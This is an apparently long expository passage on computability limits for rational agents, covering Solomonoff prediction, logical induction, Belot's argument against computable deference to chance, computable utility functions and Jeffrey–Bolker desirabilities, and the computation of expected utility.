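In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed to combine all computable hypotheses in one prior. There are only countably many computable measures, so we can call them μ₁, μ₂, μ₃, … and choose positive weights w₁, w₂, w₃, … that add up to 1. If μ(x) is the probability under μ that the sequence begins with the string x, the *universal mixture* is

ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + w₃μ₃(x) + …

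Since none of the terms is negative, ξ(x) is at least wᵢμᵢ(x) for every i. If hypothesis 5 has weight 1/1000, for instance, the mixture gives any string, however long, at least a thousandth of the probability that hypothesis 5 gives it. So the mixture gives every computable sequence a positive probability and learns them all. If the bits are drawn at random from a computable measure, the mixture's predictions also converge to that measure's with probability 1, by the Blackwell-Dubins theorem.

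Sterkenburg compares the mixture to Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach conceded that no method is sure to succeed, but hoped to show that induction succeeds whenever any method can. The inequality ξ(x) ≥ wᵢμᵢ(x) holds for all strings, including those that no computable process generates. The mixture therefore never does much worse than any particular computable method. But Putnam's argument implies that the mixture is not itself computable, as Solomonoff noted. The obstacle is that no algorithm can produce the list μ₁, μ₂, μ₃, …, even though the list exists. A program that seems to compute a measure may run forever on some string, and no algorithm can weed out all such programs.

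Solomonoff's other idea, which Leonid Levin made rigorous around 1970, is to keep the faulty programs. A machine reads an infinite series of fair coin tosses as its program and writes bits without erasing any. Let M(x) be the probability that its output begins with x. Equivalently, M(x) is the sum of 2⁻ˡ over all minimal inputs that make the machine write x, where l is the length of the input. If the machine is *universal*, which here means that it first reads a code for another machine and then imitates it, then for each computable measure μ, M(x) is at least a fixed positive multiple of μ(x) for every x, so M covers all the computable hypotheses.

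M is lower semicomputable, because we can run the machine on more and more inputs and add up the probability of those that have produced x. But it is not a probability measure, because on some inputs the machine writes x and then nothing more, so M(x0) + M(x1) can be less than M(x). Functions of this kind are called *semimeasures*. Allowing them is mathematically useful because an algorithm can list all the lower semicomputable semimeasures, and the class contains mixtures of all its own members.

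An agent who wants to predict needs the ratio M(x1)/M(x), which is harder to approximate than M because increases in the approximation to M(x1) raise it and increases in the approximation to M(x) lower it. Sterkenburg proves by a second diagonal argument that the ratio is not lower semicomputable. If it were, we could search along a row of 1s for a point where we can confirm that the ratio exceeds 1/2. Such a point must exist, since M learns the sequence of all 1s. We put a 0 there, start a new row of 1s, and repeat. This produces a computable sequence on which, infinitely often, M predicts a 1 with probability above 1/2 just before a 0. That contradicts the fact that M learns every computable sequence.

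M's predictions are only *limit-computable*, which means that an algorithm produces approximations that converge to them, but a later approximation may be less accurate than an earlier one. Someone who wants to use M has to stop approximating at some stage. If she uses a computable rule to decide when to stop, her actual predictions are computable, and Putnam's argument applies to them.

Defenders of Solomonoff's theory reply that it is an ideal, which real agents should approximate as well as they can. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that this reply conflicts with the one they need for another objection, that M depends on the choice of universal machine. In Python, a two-line program prints 0s forever, while a program that prints ten 0s and then only 1s is longer, so a Solomonoff prior based on Python would favour more 0s after the first ten. But some other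 universal machine has a shorter program for the second sequence, and its prior favours a 1. Defenders usually answer that the choice doesn't matter in the long run. Any two such priors (adjusted so that they are true probability measures) give positive probability to the same events, so with probability 1 they merge.

Neth notes that computable approximations lose this property. Each is a computable measure and so gives probability 0 to some computable sequence, and two approximations can differ about which. When they do, a theorem of Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart implies that one of them gives positive probability to *polarization*, in which shared evidence drives the two towards maximal disagreement. The original and repaired versions of Laplace's agent are an example. If both watch the bits alternate forever, the repaired one becomes almost certain that they will never stop alternating,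 while the original continues to give this probability 0. Laplace's rule counts as an approximation to M because, as Sterkenburg observes, every computable method of prediction does for a suitable universal machine and suitable limits on the machine's running time.

One could require all acceptable approximations to give probability 0 to the same events. They would then all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, which Solomonoff's theory was meant to avoid. One could also say that M gives the agent's real credences, and that the approximations only help her to calculate them. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior. Even if she can, she has to act on the approximations, which the merging theorem does not cover. The dilemma is an objection to the claim that M gives real agents a prior free of substantive assumptions. It does not affect the mathematics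 of M, and it does not trouble a subjective Bayesian, who expects priors to contain such assumptions.

### Certainty about arithmetic

Bayesian theories usually assume that an agent is certain of everything she could prove. Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for adding and multiplying the natural numbers, including the principle of induction. An algorithm can list its theorems by listing all proofs. Could a computable agent give all of these theorems probability 1?

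Suppose that she does, and that her credences in the sentences of arithmetic are coherent. In particular, she gives every contradiction probability 0, and for any sentences A and B,

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

We can use her credences to build a theory, which is a set of sentences. We list all sentences of arithmetic as A₁, A₂, A₃, … and go through them in order. At each stage, the conjunction C of the sentences chosen so far has positive probability. By the equation, at least one of "C and Aₙ" and "C and not Aₙ" also has positive probability. So we run the usual test for a positive number on both conjunctions at once, and add Aₙ or its negation depending on which test stops first.

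The resulting theory contains each sentence or its negation, and an algorithm can decide which. The theory is consistent, because any finite part of it has positive probability. It also contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic, because the negation of a theorem has probability 0 and so cannot pass the test.

The Gödel–Rosser theorem rules out such a theory. The proof uses a program q that finds its own code and runs our algorithm to check whether the theory contains the sentence "q prints 0". If it does, q prints 1 and stops. If the theory contains the negation instead, q prints 0 and stops. Either way q halts, and Peano arithmetic proves what q printed, since a proof can follow its finitely many steps. The theory therefore contains both "q prints 0" and its negation, which contradicts its consistency. So no coherent computable credence function gives every theorem of Peano arithmetic probability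 1.

Being less than certain of the axioms does not avoid the problem. Robinson arithmetic, which consists of seven elementary axioms about zero, successors, addition and multiplication, is enough to prove what any halting program prints. If a coherent computable agent gave the conjunction of these axioms any positive probability, she could conditionalize on it. Her new credences would be coherent and computable, and they would give every theorem of Robinson arithmetic probability 1, so the same argument would apply. She must therefore be certain that at least one of the seven axioms is false.

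An agent with computable, coherent credences can be certain of every logical truth. Suppose she is certain that there is only one number, which is its own successor and its own sum and product with itself. An algorithm can check whether any sentence is true in this one-number world. If she gives the true sentences probability 1 and the others probability 0, her credences are computable and coherent, and she is certain of every logical truth. When there are infinitely many numbers, the difficulty comes from multiplication. An algorithm can decide all sentences about the natural numbers that mention only addition and order, so a computable agent can be certain of exactly the true ones. The same limited vocabulary made a fair lottery on the natural numbers computable.

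### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) drops the assumption that the agent has one fixed credence function. A *logical inductor* is an algorithm that produces a sequence of belief states P₁, P₂, P₃, …, one for each day. Every day it sets prices for sentences as if in a betting market, where a ticket on a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true. Meanwhile, a theorem prover gradually publishes theorems. The traders are programs that run in polynomial time. By definition, no trader can make unlimited profits against a logical inductor while risking only a limited amount of money.

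Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable algorithm satisfies this condition. The price of each sentence converges, and the limiting prices are coherent and give every theorem probability 1. By the argument above, the limit is not computable. Each day's prices are computable, but some are incoherent, and some theorems are still priced below $1. No algorithm can compute how many days to wait before the price of any given sentence is within 1/100 of its limit. If one could do this for every sentence and every accuracy, the limit would be computable.

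The condition still constrains prices in the meantime. Suppose an efficient program writes down a list of theorems, one a day, whose proofs are much too long to find in time. The price of the nth theorem on day n still approaches a dollar as n grows, since otherwise a trader could profit by always buying that day's theorem. Similarly, if no efficient trader can predict the distant digits of π better than chance, the price of "this digit is 7" will be about ten cents before anyone has calculated the digit. So an agent can have sensible credences about mathematics despite the impossibility theorem, but they have to change as she thinks, even when she observes nothing new.

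### Listening to an honest speaker

An agent can run into the same obstacle without trying to have opinions about all of arithmetic. When somebody chooses which facts to report, Bayesians advise conditioning on the event that she reported X, rather than just on X. This is the standard treatment of *filtered evidence*, and it requires the listener to think about how the speaker selects her reports. In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, Abram Demski argues that the listener's task can be uncomputable even if the speaker's next remark is easy to predict. He claims that a Bayesian listener can't satisfy all of these conditions:

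- For every c.e. set of statements, she gives some probability to the speaker listing that set.
- She believes the speaker to be honest, so that P(X | the speaker claims X) = 1.
- Her credences in a sentence and its negation never add up to more than 1.
- Her credences are computable.

The first condition is consistent with Putnam's theorem because the listener doesn't need to consider every order in which the speaker might make her statements. The speaker can stay silent, or repeat "1 = 1", while she works on a long calculation. Every c.e. set therefore has a slow listing that is easy to compute step by step, and one computable prior can cover all the easy listings.

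Suppose the speaker slowly lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic. The listener gave this listing a positive prior probability, so after finitely many remarks she is, say, 90% confident that it will continue. She believes that the speaker is honest, so her credence in each theorem must already be at least 0.9, including theorems she hasn't yet heard. By the third condition, her credence in any sentence that the axioms refute is at most 0.1. Consider a program like q that approximates her credence in "this program prints 0" to within 0.1, prints 1 if the result is above 1/2, and prints 0 otherwise. If it prints 1, the axioms refute the sentence, but her credence in it is above 0.4. If it prints 0, the axioms prove the sentence, but her credence in it is at most 0.6. Both cases contradict the bounds on her credences.

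Demski labels the result "Theorem(/Conjecture)" and gives only a proof sketch, with some notes on how to formalize it. The hard part is specifying how sentences of arithmetic correspond to events in the listener's probability space when she does not know all their logical relations. The argument requires her confidence in the listing to exceed 1/2 by a fixed margin. A computable agent can give every theorem a probability above 1/2 if the excess can be arbitrarily small. For example, it can assign 1/2 + 2⁻ᵗ to a theorem whose first proof turns up after t steps, 1/2 − 2⁻ᵗ to the theorem's negation, and exactly 1/2 to every undecidable sentence.

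Demski argues that even if no speaker is perfectly honest, the listener only has to regard perfect honesty as possible, because her credences conditional on honesty will then be uncomputable. He admits that he has no strong argument against giving perfect honesty probability 0.

Another option is to drop the first condition. Demski mentions a computable prior, devised by Sam Eisenstat, with which an agent believes whatever an honest speaker proves to it. But the agent learns poorly, because it expects to observe any general law directly sooner or later and so barely generalizes from instances of the law. Logical inductors relax the coherence requirement instead, and they can take in X itself without separately modeling how the report came about. Demski still finds the orthodox treatment compelling in practice, since he has no realistic example in which it fails.

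### Deferring to chance

If an agent knows only that a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, her credence in heads should be 0.8. David Lewis based his *Principal Principle* on this idea. It says roughly that an agent's credence in an event, given that its chance is x, should be x. The principle also applies when she is unsure of the chance. In one of Lewis's examples, her credence is 0.27 that the chance of heads is 0.5, 0.22 that it is 0.35, and 0.51 that it is 0.8. Her credence in heads should then be 0.135 + 0.077 + 0.408 = 0.62.

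Lewis also thought that facts about chance depend entirely on the pattern of events in the world. On his *Best System* account, the chances in a world are whatever its ideal scientific theory implies, and the ideal theory is the one that best balances simplicity and informativeness. Belot (2023), in *That Does Not Compute*, shows that no computable agent can satisfy both parts of Lewis's view when it is made precise in one natural way.

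Belot models the complete history of a world as an infinite sequence of bits. A *chance law* is a probability measure λ on such sequences, and its *chance hypothesis* Λ is the set of worlds whose chances λ gives. An agent with prior P defers to chance if, for every chance law λ and every event A,

P(A | Λ) = λ(A).

On the Best System account, we have to compare candidate theories by ordinary scientific standards. Belot takes this to require that the theories have finite specifications, so he allows only computable measures as chance laws. He then argues for two further conditions.

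The first is that each world must be Martin-Löf random relative to its own chance law. Otherwise, a computable agent who saw enough of the world's history could reject the law at any level of statistical significance, and the law would hardly be the best summary of that world.

He also requires every computable sequence to have some chance law. For a world that alternates between 0 and 1 forever, an obvious candidate is the measure that gives this sequence probability 1. Every computable sequence S has a candidate of this kind. A simpler law might sometimes strike a better balance, but it is implausible that such an orderly world would have no law at all by scientific standards.

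Together these conditions rule out a computable prior. Let λ be the chance law of a computable sequence S. If λ gave S probability 0, an algorithm could find, for each n, an initial string of S with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ. Those strings would form a test that S fails, so S would not be random relative to λ. Hence λ gives S a positive probability. The agent must also give Λ a positive probability, because otherwise P(A | Λ) would be undefined. Since S belongs to Λ,

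P({S}) = P(Λ) · λ({S}) > 0.

This holds for every computable S, so the agent would give every computable sequence positive probability. Putnam's argument shows that no computable prior can do this.

Belot's longer paper tests five simple theories of chance in the same way, and no computable prior defers to any of them. Two of the theories have so many chance laws that no prior can defer to them, computable or not. In one of these, the chance of a 1 is its long-run frequency. There are uncountably many possible frequencies, and a prior can give positive probability to only countably many disjoint hypotheses. If the theory is restricted to computable frequencies, some priors do defer to it, but Belot proves that none of them is computable. From a computable one, he could construct a machine that learns the binary digits of every computable number between 0 and 1, and no such machine exists.

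Belot thinks we should reject an uncomputable requirement of this kind, just as we should reject a requirement that rational agents solve the halting problem. He considers several ways to avoid the problem. Allowing credences that are only finitely additive doesn't help, because the diagonal argument uses only the probabilities of finite strings. Some philosophers require deference only to chance hypotheses with positive credence. Under this weaker requirement, an agent who is certain that the coin is fair can satisfy the frequency theory while ignoring any amount of evidence that it is biased. Belot rejects this version because he thinks a rational agent should be able to learn what the chances are.

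Another option is to ask only that the agent's predictions approach the chances as she sees more of the world. If the chance law is a coin with a computable bias, the predictions of Laplace's rule converge to that bias with probability 1. But Belot notes that for deterministic laws this weaker demand is no easier to meet than the original one, so a computable agent still can't learn them all.

The most promising reply is to recognize fewer chance laws. Belot proves that a computable prior can defer to a theory of chance if three conditions hold: each law gives its own chance hypothesis probability 1, one program computes all the laws, and at least one law gives every finite string a positive probability. The agent can mix the laws with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. For example, a theory could assign deterministic laws to the sequences that programs can print in polynomial time. It could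 assign a coin with the matching bias to any other sequence in which the frequency of 1s is a fraction strictly between 0 and 1, and treat the remaining sequences as lawless. This fits the idea that a best system must be reasonably simple. However, the boundary is arbitrary, since the theory could always assign deterministic laws to a few more computable sequences and a computable prior could still defer to it.

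Putnam's and Belot's arguments concern demands that cover all algorithms, including one that uses the agent's own credences to contradict them. If the agent is certain about arithmetic, its credences encode what an arbitrary program will print, which is undecidable. A computable agent can do much better when one algorithm covers all the cases, as it does for polynomial-time sequences, sentences about addition, and uniformly computable chance laws.

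## Computable utility functions on outcomes and on events

Computability restricts an agent's utilities differently from her credences. Credences are assigned to events, which often have finite codes. Most decision theorists define utility functions on complete outcomes, which may each contain infinitely many facts. A machine can read only finitely many of these facts before it must produce some output.

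### One horizon for all histories

A utility function u on a computable Polish space is *computable* if some type-two machine turns every code of an outcome x into a code of u(x). Given the code of x and a number n, the machine returns a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of u(x). For example, an outcome could be a *history*, an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s that records whether something good happened each day. The sequence serves as its own code. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, use the same definition for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error how to act, and call the function an objective.

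The machine reads only finitely many days before it writes each fraction, so computable utility functions on histories are continuous, like computable functions on the real numbers. Histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility.

A single number of days is enough for all histories. The strings long enough for the machine to write its fraction give cylinders that cover the whole space and, as with the events about coin tosses, finitely many of these cylinders already cover it. Mathematicians call this property of the space *compactness*. The length of the longest string in the finite cover is the number of days. More generally, if a question is settled after finitely many days in every history, then there is one day by which it is settled in all of them.

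Yang and colleagues note that an algorithm can find this day, the horizon H, for any desired accuracy. It can run the machine on all strings of length 1, then length 2, and so on, until it reaches a length at which the machine needs no more days for any string.

A computable utility function on histories must also be bounded. If we ask for utilities to within 1, the machine writes at most one fraction for each of the 2ᴴ strings of length H. No history can have a utility more than 1 above the largest of these fractions or more than 1 below the smallest.

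Suppose an agent's utility is the number of good days before the first bad one. This utility has no upper bound, so it isn't computable, whatever value we give to a history without bad days. But if the machine receives the outcome as a whole number, such as 12, the same utility is trivial to compute, because the number gives the length of the run. The whole numbers and the real line are not compact, and computable utilities on them can be unbounded, the simplest being u(x) = x.

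The same distinction matters for the St. Petersburg paradox, in which a prize doubles with every coin toss before the first head, so its expected value is infinite. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) lists this among the paradoxes that a computable utility function avoids. That is true if the outcome is the series of tosses, but if the outcome is the amount of money won, a utility equal to that amount is computable and the paradox remains.

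Compactness also guarantees that some history has the highest utility. We can divide the histories into those that begin with 0 and those that begin with 1. At least one group has utilities arbitrarily close to the least upper bound over all histories. We choose that group's first digit, then choose each later digit in the same way. By continuity, the resulting history's utility equals that bound.

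However, there may be no algorithm that prints a best history. For example, let a history be a list of verdicts on the sentences of arithmetic, where 1 means accepting a sentence and 0 means accepting its negation. A program searches for a contradiction between the verdicts and Peano arithmetic. The utility is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ if the program finds one after k steps, and 1 if it never does. This utility is computable, since n steps of searching determine it to within 2⁻ⁿ. The list of all arithmetical truths has utility 1. But any list with utility 1 is a consistent theory that contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic and decides every sentence. By the Gödel–Rosser theorem, no algorithm can print such a list, so a computable agent can get arbitrarily close to utility 1 without reaching it.

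### Discounted and average rewards

Economists and computer scientists often use a utility function that adds up daily rewards and gives later ones less weight. With rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, it is

u = r₀ + 0.9r₁ + 0.9²r₂ + 0.9³r₃ + …

The sum is at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The terms after the first k add at most 10 · 0.9ᵏ. Since 10 · 0.9⁶⁶ is about 0.0096, the first 66 terms determine the utility to within 0.01. Each further decimal place takes about 22 more terms.

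The utility function can still be computable when the reward for a day depends on earlier days. Yang and colleagues prove this for *reward machines*, which have finitely many internal states and give a reward that depends on how the state changes. Such a machine can give a smaller reward for reaching a goal after an accident. If no reward is larger than r and the discount factor is γ, the discounted rewards after the first H add up to at most rγᴴ/(1 − γ), so a program can compute in advance how many rewards it must add to reach a given precision.

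The rewards must have a common limit. Yang and colleagues describe the domain of an objective as compact in general, but it is compact only if each day has finitely many possible entries. If a daily reward can be any rational number, a single late reward can be large enough to cancel the discount, so the discounted sum is no longer continuous. The discount factor must also be computable. With Specker's number s as the factor, the utility is continuous, but a history whose only reward is 1 on the second day has utility s, which is not computable.

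Someone who objects to discounting might prefer the long-run average,

lim (r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁)/n.

No finite part of a history constrains this average. After any first million days, the average is 1 if all later days are good and 0 if they are all bad. A machine that estimates the average from those million days will therefore be off by more than 1/4 for at least one of these continuations. This argument relies only on Yang and colleagues' definition of a continuous objective, though the argument itself is not theirs.

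A computable utility function on histories can't give an extra good day the same positive value whenever it comes. If two histories differ only on day n, they agree on all earlier days, so the difference between their utilities must shrink towards 0 as n grows. An agent can give the first billion years equal weight, but the weights must eventually fall towards 0.

### The button

Demski thinks that requiring computability excludes sensible preferences. Suppose an agent gets 10 units of utility if she ever pushes a certain button and 0 if she never does. (Demski's version gives her −10 for never pushing, but the argument is the same.) A history records a 1 on the day she pushes and a 0 on every other day. For any m, the history in which she first pushes on day m + 1 matches the all-0 history for the first m days but is worth 10 units more. Her utility function is therefore not continuous,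 so no machine can compute it.

Demski opposes a view he calls *reductive utility*, which assumes that outcomes are complete physical descriptions of the world, that preferences come from a utility function on these outcomes, and that this function is computable. He grants that the third assumption sounds natural. An agent has to use her utilities in calculations, and it is hard to see what it would mean for a computable agent to have uncomputable preferences. But the button preference is easy to understand. Someone who wants a disease to disappear eventually, no matter when, has a preference of the same form.

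One reader replied that Demski had chosen the wrong outcomes. If the only outcomes are "push" and "no push", a table with two entries is enough. Demski answered that the agent observes single days, and she cannot learn from any day's observation that she will never push. She may care how good each day is as well as whether she ever pushes.

Adding a symbol at the start of each history to show whether it contains a push also makes the utility computable. But a 1 followed by endless 0s would then describe no history. Demski challenged his critics to find a code in which the utility is computable, every history has a description, and every sequence of symbols describes some history.

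No code can do this if a machine must also be able to recover the daily record from it. With such a code, a fixed number of initial symbols would be enough to identify the sequences with utility 10. For each of these, a machine could search the daily record until it found the push. By compactness, it would never need to read more than some fixed number of symbols, so it could find only finitely many dates, whereas a push can come on any day.

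Others proposed weakening the computability requirement. A program can approximate the agent's utility from below by printing 0 until it finds a push and then printing 10. But suppose a second button lowers her utility by 10 if anyone ever pushes it. The program's estimate may then rise to 10 and later fall back to 0, or fall to -10 and later rise back to 0, so it is neither a lower nor an upper bound. This utility is only limit-computable, like Solomonoff's predictions.

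Another objection is that an agent with this kind of utility can always put off pushing. On any given day, she loses nothing by waiting, because she can still push tomorrow. If she reasons like this every day, she never pushes and ends up with 0. When she gains nothing by waiting, she can avoid this by pushing at once. But suppose a push on day n is worth 10 − 2⁻ⁿ. Then pushing on each day is slightly better than pushing the day before, so no day is best, and never pushing is the worst option. A critic of the post concluded that discontinuous utility functions are strange and poorly motivated, since an optimal plan may not exist. Demski replied that an agent could accept a plan with a small loss instead of seeking the best one. For example, by pushing on day 10, she loses less than a thousandth of a unit.

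Computable utilities are also preferable for learning. Yang and colleagues prove that every computable objective is *PAC-learnable* ("probably approximately correct"). This means that an algorithm can, with high probability, find a nearly optimal policy in an unknown environment with finitely many states and actions. The number of steps required depends only on the number of states and actions, the accuracy and the permitted probability of failure. The proof cuts every history off at the horizon and applies a known algorithm to the resulting finite problem. Yang and colleagues had earlier shown that such learning is impossible for infinite-horizon objectives in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the button eventually works".

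Suppose the agent has to choose one of two rooms and stay there. In one room the button never works, and in the other it works each day with probability p > 0. The second room is worth 10 however small p is, because the button will eventually work with probability 1. But if she doesn't know p, no fixed number of trials is enough to tell the rooms apart. With discounted rewards the problem disappears, because a tiny p makes both rooms almost worthless, so the wrong choice loses her very little utility.

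These are good reasons to want computable utilities, but they do not show that nobody has uncomputable ones. Another reader remarked that a preference does not become yours because it would be easier to satisfy. The later review of Demski's post is more cautious. The reviewer doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions and would rather understand the computable case properly before generalizing.

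### Assigning values to events

Demski keeps the button preference and gives up the idea that the agent must evaluate complete histories. He adopts a theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey presented in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and for which Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, stated an existence theorem. Jeffrey assigned values, or *desirabilities*, to events, including the agent's own acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains the basic rule: the desirability of an event is the average desirability of the different ways it can occur, weighted by how probable each is given the event. For two incompatible events A and B of positive probability,

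Des(A or B) = Des(A) · P(A | A or B) + Des(B) · P(B | A or B).

Take the traveller on the express train, who has probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for arriving on time, arriving late and not arriving, and utilities of 10, 6 and 0. For her, the desirability of "I arrive" is

(0.8/0.9) · 10 + (0.1/0.9) · 6 ≈ 9.56.

Averaging this with the 0 for not arriving gives 0.9 · 9.56 + 0.1 · 0 = 8.6, the expected utility of the express. The parts don't have to be complete outcomes. She could divide "I arrive late" by the length of the delay, and each of those events by the weather, without ever reaching a final description.

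Schwarz points out in *A note on the scaling of desirability* that desirabilities depend on beliefs as well as tastes. If the traveller comes to think a delay is more likely, "I arrive" becomes less desirable to her, even though her dislike of delays hasn't changed.

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* presents the same theory using the probability P and a function v, which can take negative values. The desirability of A is v(A)/P(A), and the averaging rule means that v(A or B) = v(A) + v(B) for incompatible events. If an algorithm can compute v and P for all simple events, it can also compute the desirability of any simple event with positive probability, using the same method of division as for conditional probabilities. When the agent conditionalizes on E, the new desirability of A is the old desirability of "A and E".

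For the button, Demski sketches an agent who gives probability 1/2 to a push never happening and 2⁻⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ to its happening on day t. In other words, she thinks there is an even chance that a fair toss decides each day whether the push happens, until it does. He does not work out her values, but the averaging rule determines them. Let Nₙ be the event that there is no push in the first n days. Its probability is 1/2 + 1/2 · 2⁻ⁿ, and the second term is the part in which a push still comes later. So

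Des(Nₙ) = 10 · (1/2 · 2⁻ⁿ)/(1/2 + 1/2 · 2⁻ⁿ) = 10/(2ⁿ + 1).

The value is 5 before the first day, 10/3 after one day without a push, 2 after two days, and less than 0.01 after ten. The averaging rule holds at each step. For example, the push comes on the first day with probability 1/4, and 1/4 · 10 + 3/4 · 10/3 = 5. A simple event that guarantees a push is worth 10, and averaging gives the value of every other simple event of positive probability. A short program can compute all these values, although no program can compute the utility of single histories. The agent's estimate falls towards 0 as days pass without a push, and she never has to establish that the push will not come.

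Demski observes that an agent with these values would push immediately. But if the decision is hers, it is odd that she assigns a probability of only 1/4 to pushing on the first day. The numbers make more sense for a spectator, and he offers them only to show how someone can update discontinuous preferences coherently.

The long-run average becomes manageable in the same way. Suppose heads means a good day for the earlier agent, who gives probability 1/4 to the coin being fair and 3/4 to its landing heads a third of the time. The average reward will almost certainly equal the coin's probability of heads, so its expected value always equals her probability that the next day will be good, which is 3/8 at the start and 7/18 after one good day. She can compute these values even though no finite part of a history constrains the average itself.

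### What the agent still has to compute

Jeffrey and Bolker did not design their theory for computable agents, and Bolker's version has too many events for such an agent to represent. According to *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, its algebra of events is atomless, so every possible event contains a smaller one, and complete, so every collection of events has a union. Like any infinite σ-algebra, such an algebra is uncountable, so most of its events have no finite code. A computable agent has to use a countable algebra instead, and the averaging rule still works on one. Gaifman and Liu's version of Savage's theory uses a countable algebra.

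An agent still has a utility function on histories if her values for the simple events about histories are coherent and bounded. The Radon–Nikodym theorem, a standard result of measure theory, implies that these values are averages of some such function, which is unique except on a set of probability 0. As she observes more days, the desirability of what she has seen converges with probability 1 to the utility of the actual history. With this approach, she therefore does not have to compute that utility. This fits Demski's remark in a reply that if expectations on events come first, it is natural to suppose that the underlying function on worlds is not computable.

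Whether she can compute the expectations depends on her credences. The review of Demski's post describes a case in which she can't. Someone generates a random program by tossing a coin, and a device pushes the button on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. The distribution over histories is computable and easy to simulate. But the probability that the device ever pushes the button is the probability that a random program halts, which is called Chaitin's constant. Like Specker's s, it is lower semicomputable but not computable. Before the first day, her expected utility is ten times this constant, so it isn't computable either.

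The reviewer asks how often the utility is uncomputable while all the relevant expectations are computable. In the button example, let B be the event that a push ever happens, and suppose the agent's credences about simple events are computable. Then she can compute her values for simple events exactly when she can compute P(B), and computable credences about each finite stretch of days don't guarantee that she can. The desirability of a simple event A is 10 · P(B | A), so an algorithm that computes all these values also computes P(B), which is a tenth of the value of the certain event. Conversely, suppose P(B) is computable. Since B is c.e. open, the result by Huttegger and colleagues about adding events to an algebra shows that P(A and B) is uniformly computable for all simple events A, and hence so are the desirabilities.

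The post's second motive is that utilities on physical descriptions seem to require a way of detecting beauty or consciousness in an arrangement of particles, whereas values on events can refer to such things directly. The reviewer agrees that this is a real problem but thinks Jeffrey's theory only hints at a solution, because it specifies neither the language in which the agent forms her propositions nor how she revises their values.

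Coherent values also do not stop an agent from procrastinating. Suppose she is certain that she will push the button eventually. Then Nₙ is worth 10 to her for every n, the same as pushing today. If later pushes are worth slightly more, every day she prefers to wait, and her values remain coherent and computable. Demski prefers to base an agent's expectations on logical induction rather than on Jeffrey's axioms, but he acknowledges that such an agent could also wait forever. Logical induction does not guarantee correct beliefs about whether a program halts or whether someone will stop procrastinating, and no finite number of days without a push contradicts the belief that she will push eventually.

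## Computing expected utility and choosing between gambles

An agent with a computable utility function can approximate the value of any single outcome. To choose between gambles, she also needs their expected utilities. When a gamble P has infinitely many possible outcomes, the weighted average of their utilities is an integral instead of a finite sum:

EU(P) = ∫ u dP.

The code of a gamble P is again a sequence of simple gambles whose nth term lies within 2⁻ⁿ of P in the Prokhorov metric. Whether a machine can compute the expected utility EU(P) from this code depends mainly on whether the utilities are bounded.

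### Bounded utilities

Suppose u is computable and u(x) lies between −M and M for every outcome x, where M is a known number. Hoyrup and Rojas prove that a single machine then computes EU(P) from the code of any gamble P.

The method is easiest to follow when u has a limited slope, so that two outcomes at distance d never differ in utility by more than L · d. The machine takes a simple gamble Q from the code, multiplies the utility of each prize by its share, and adds up the products. To bound the error, suppose Q is within ε of P. A standard theorem lets us pair the outcomes of P with those of Q so that, except with probability ε, paired outcomes are no more than ε apart. The close pairs contribute at most Lε to the error. The remaining pairs may differ in utility by as much as 2M, but their total probability is at most ε. Hence

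|EU(P) − EU(Q)| ≤ (L + 2M)ε.

For example, let the prize be a share x of a harvest, between 0 and 1, with utility u(x) = x(2 − x), so that each extra bit adds less utility than the one before. The slope is never more than 2 and no two utilities differ by more than 1, so replacing a gamble with one at most ε away changes the expected utility by at most 3ε. If all shares are equally likely, the expected utility is 2/3. Replacing this gamble with four equally likely prizes of 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8 gives 43/64, or about 0.672. The actual error is about 0.005, but the bound is 3/8 because the gambles may be 1/8 apart. With 256 midpoints, the bound is below 0.01.

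Some bounded utility functions, such as √x near 0, have unbounded slope. Hoyrup and Rojas build up the expected utility of these functions in layers. For example, the traveller on the express train has probability 0.9 of arriving, which is worth at least 6 to her, and probability 0.8 of arriving on time, which is worth another 4. Her expected utility is 6 · 0.9 + 4 · 0.8 = 8.6, as before. In general, the event that u(x) exceeds a given fraction is c.e. open, because a machine can confirm it by approximating u(x). A machine can therefore approximate the probability of each layer from below. This method gives lower bounds that converge to M + EU(P) when applied to M + u, which is never negative. When applied to M − u, it gives lower bounds on M − EU(P), and so upper bounds on EU(P). The machine stops when the two bounds on EU(P) are close enough.

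Every bounded utility function has a whole number as a bound, and every whole number is computable, so a machine for a single utility function can have a bound built in. A machine that must handle many utility functions needs a bound for each function as well as a program for it. If histories have finitely many possible entries each day, the machine can find a bound itself by computing the horizon for an accuracy of 1.

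### A small chance of a large prize

Suppose that utility equals money and has no upper limit. Let Gₙ be the gamble that pays n dollars with probability 1/n and otherwise nothing. Its expected utility is n · 1/n = 1 for every n. But the probability that Gₙ pays anything is only 1/n, so as n grows, these gambles converge in the Prokhorov metric to the gamble that pays 0 for certain, whose expected utility is 0.

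Expected utility is therefore discontinuous, and no machine can compute it from the codes. If a machine receives a code of "0 for certain" in which every entry is that gamble itself, it must eventually write a fraction of at most 1/4. Suppose it has read the entries up to number m by then. The gamble Gₙ with n = 2ᵐ is within 2⁻ᵐ of all those entries, so some code of Gₙ begins with the same entries. The machine also writes a fraction of at most 1/4 on that code, although Gₙ has expected utility 1.

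The same argument applies to any gamble and any amount. No finite part of a code rules out a one-in-a-billion chance of winning a trillion dollars, which would add a thousand dollars to the gamble's value, or the same chance of winning a thousand times as much, which would add a million. If losses are unlimited too, no finite part of the code gives any information about the gamble's value.

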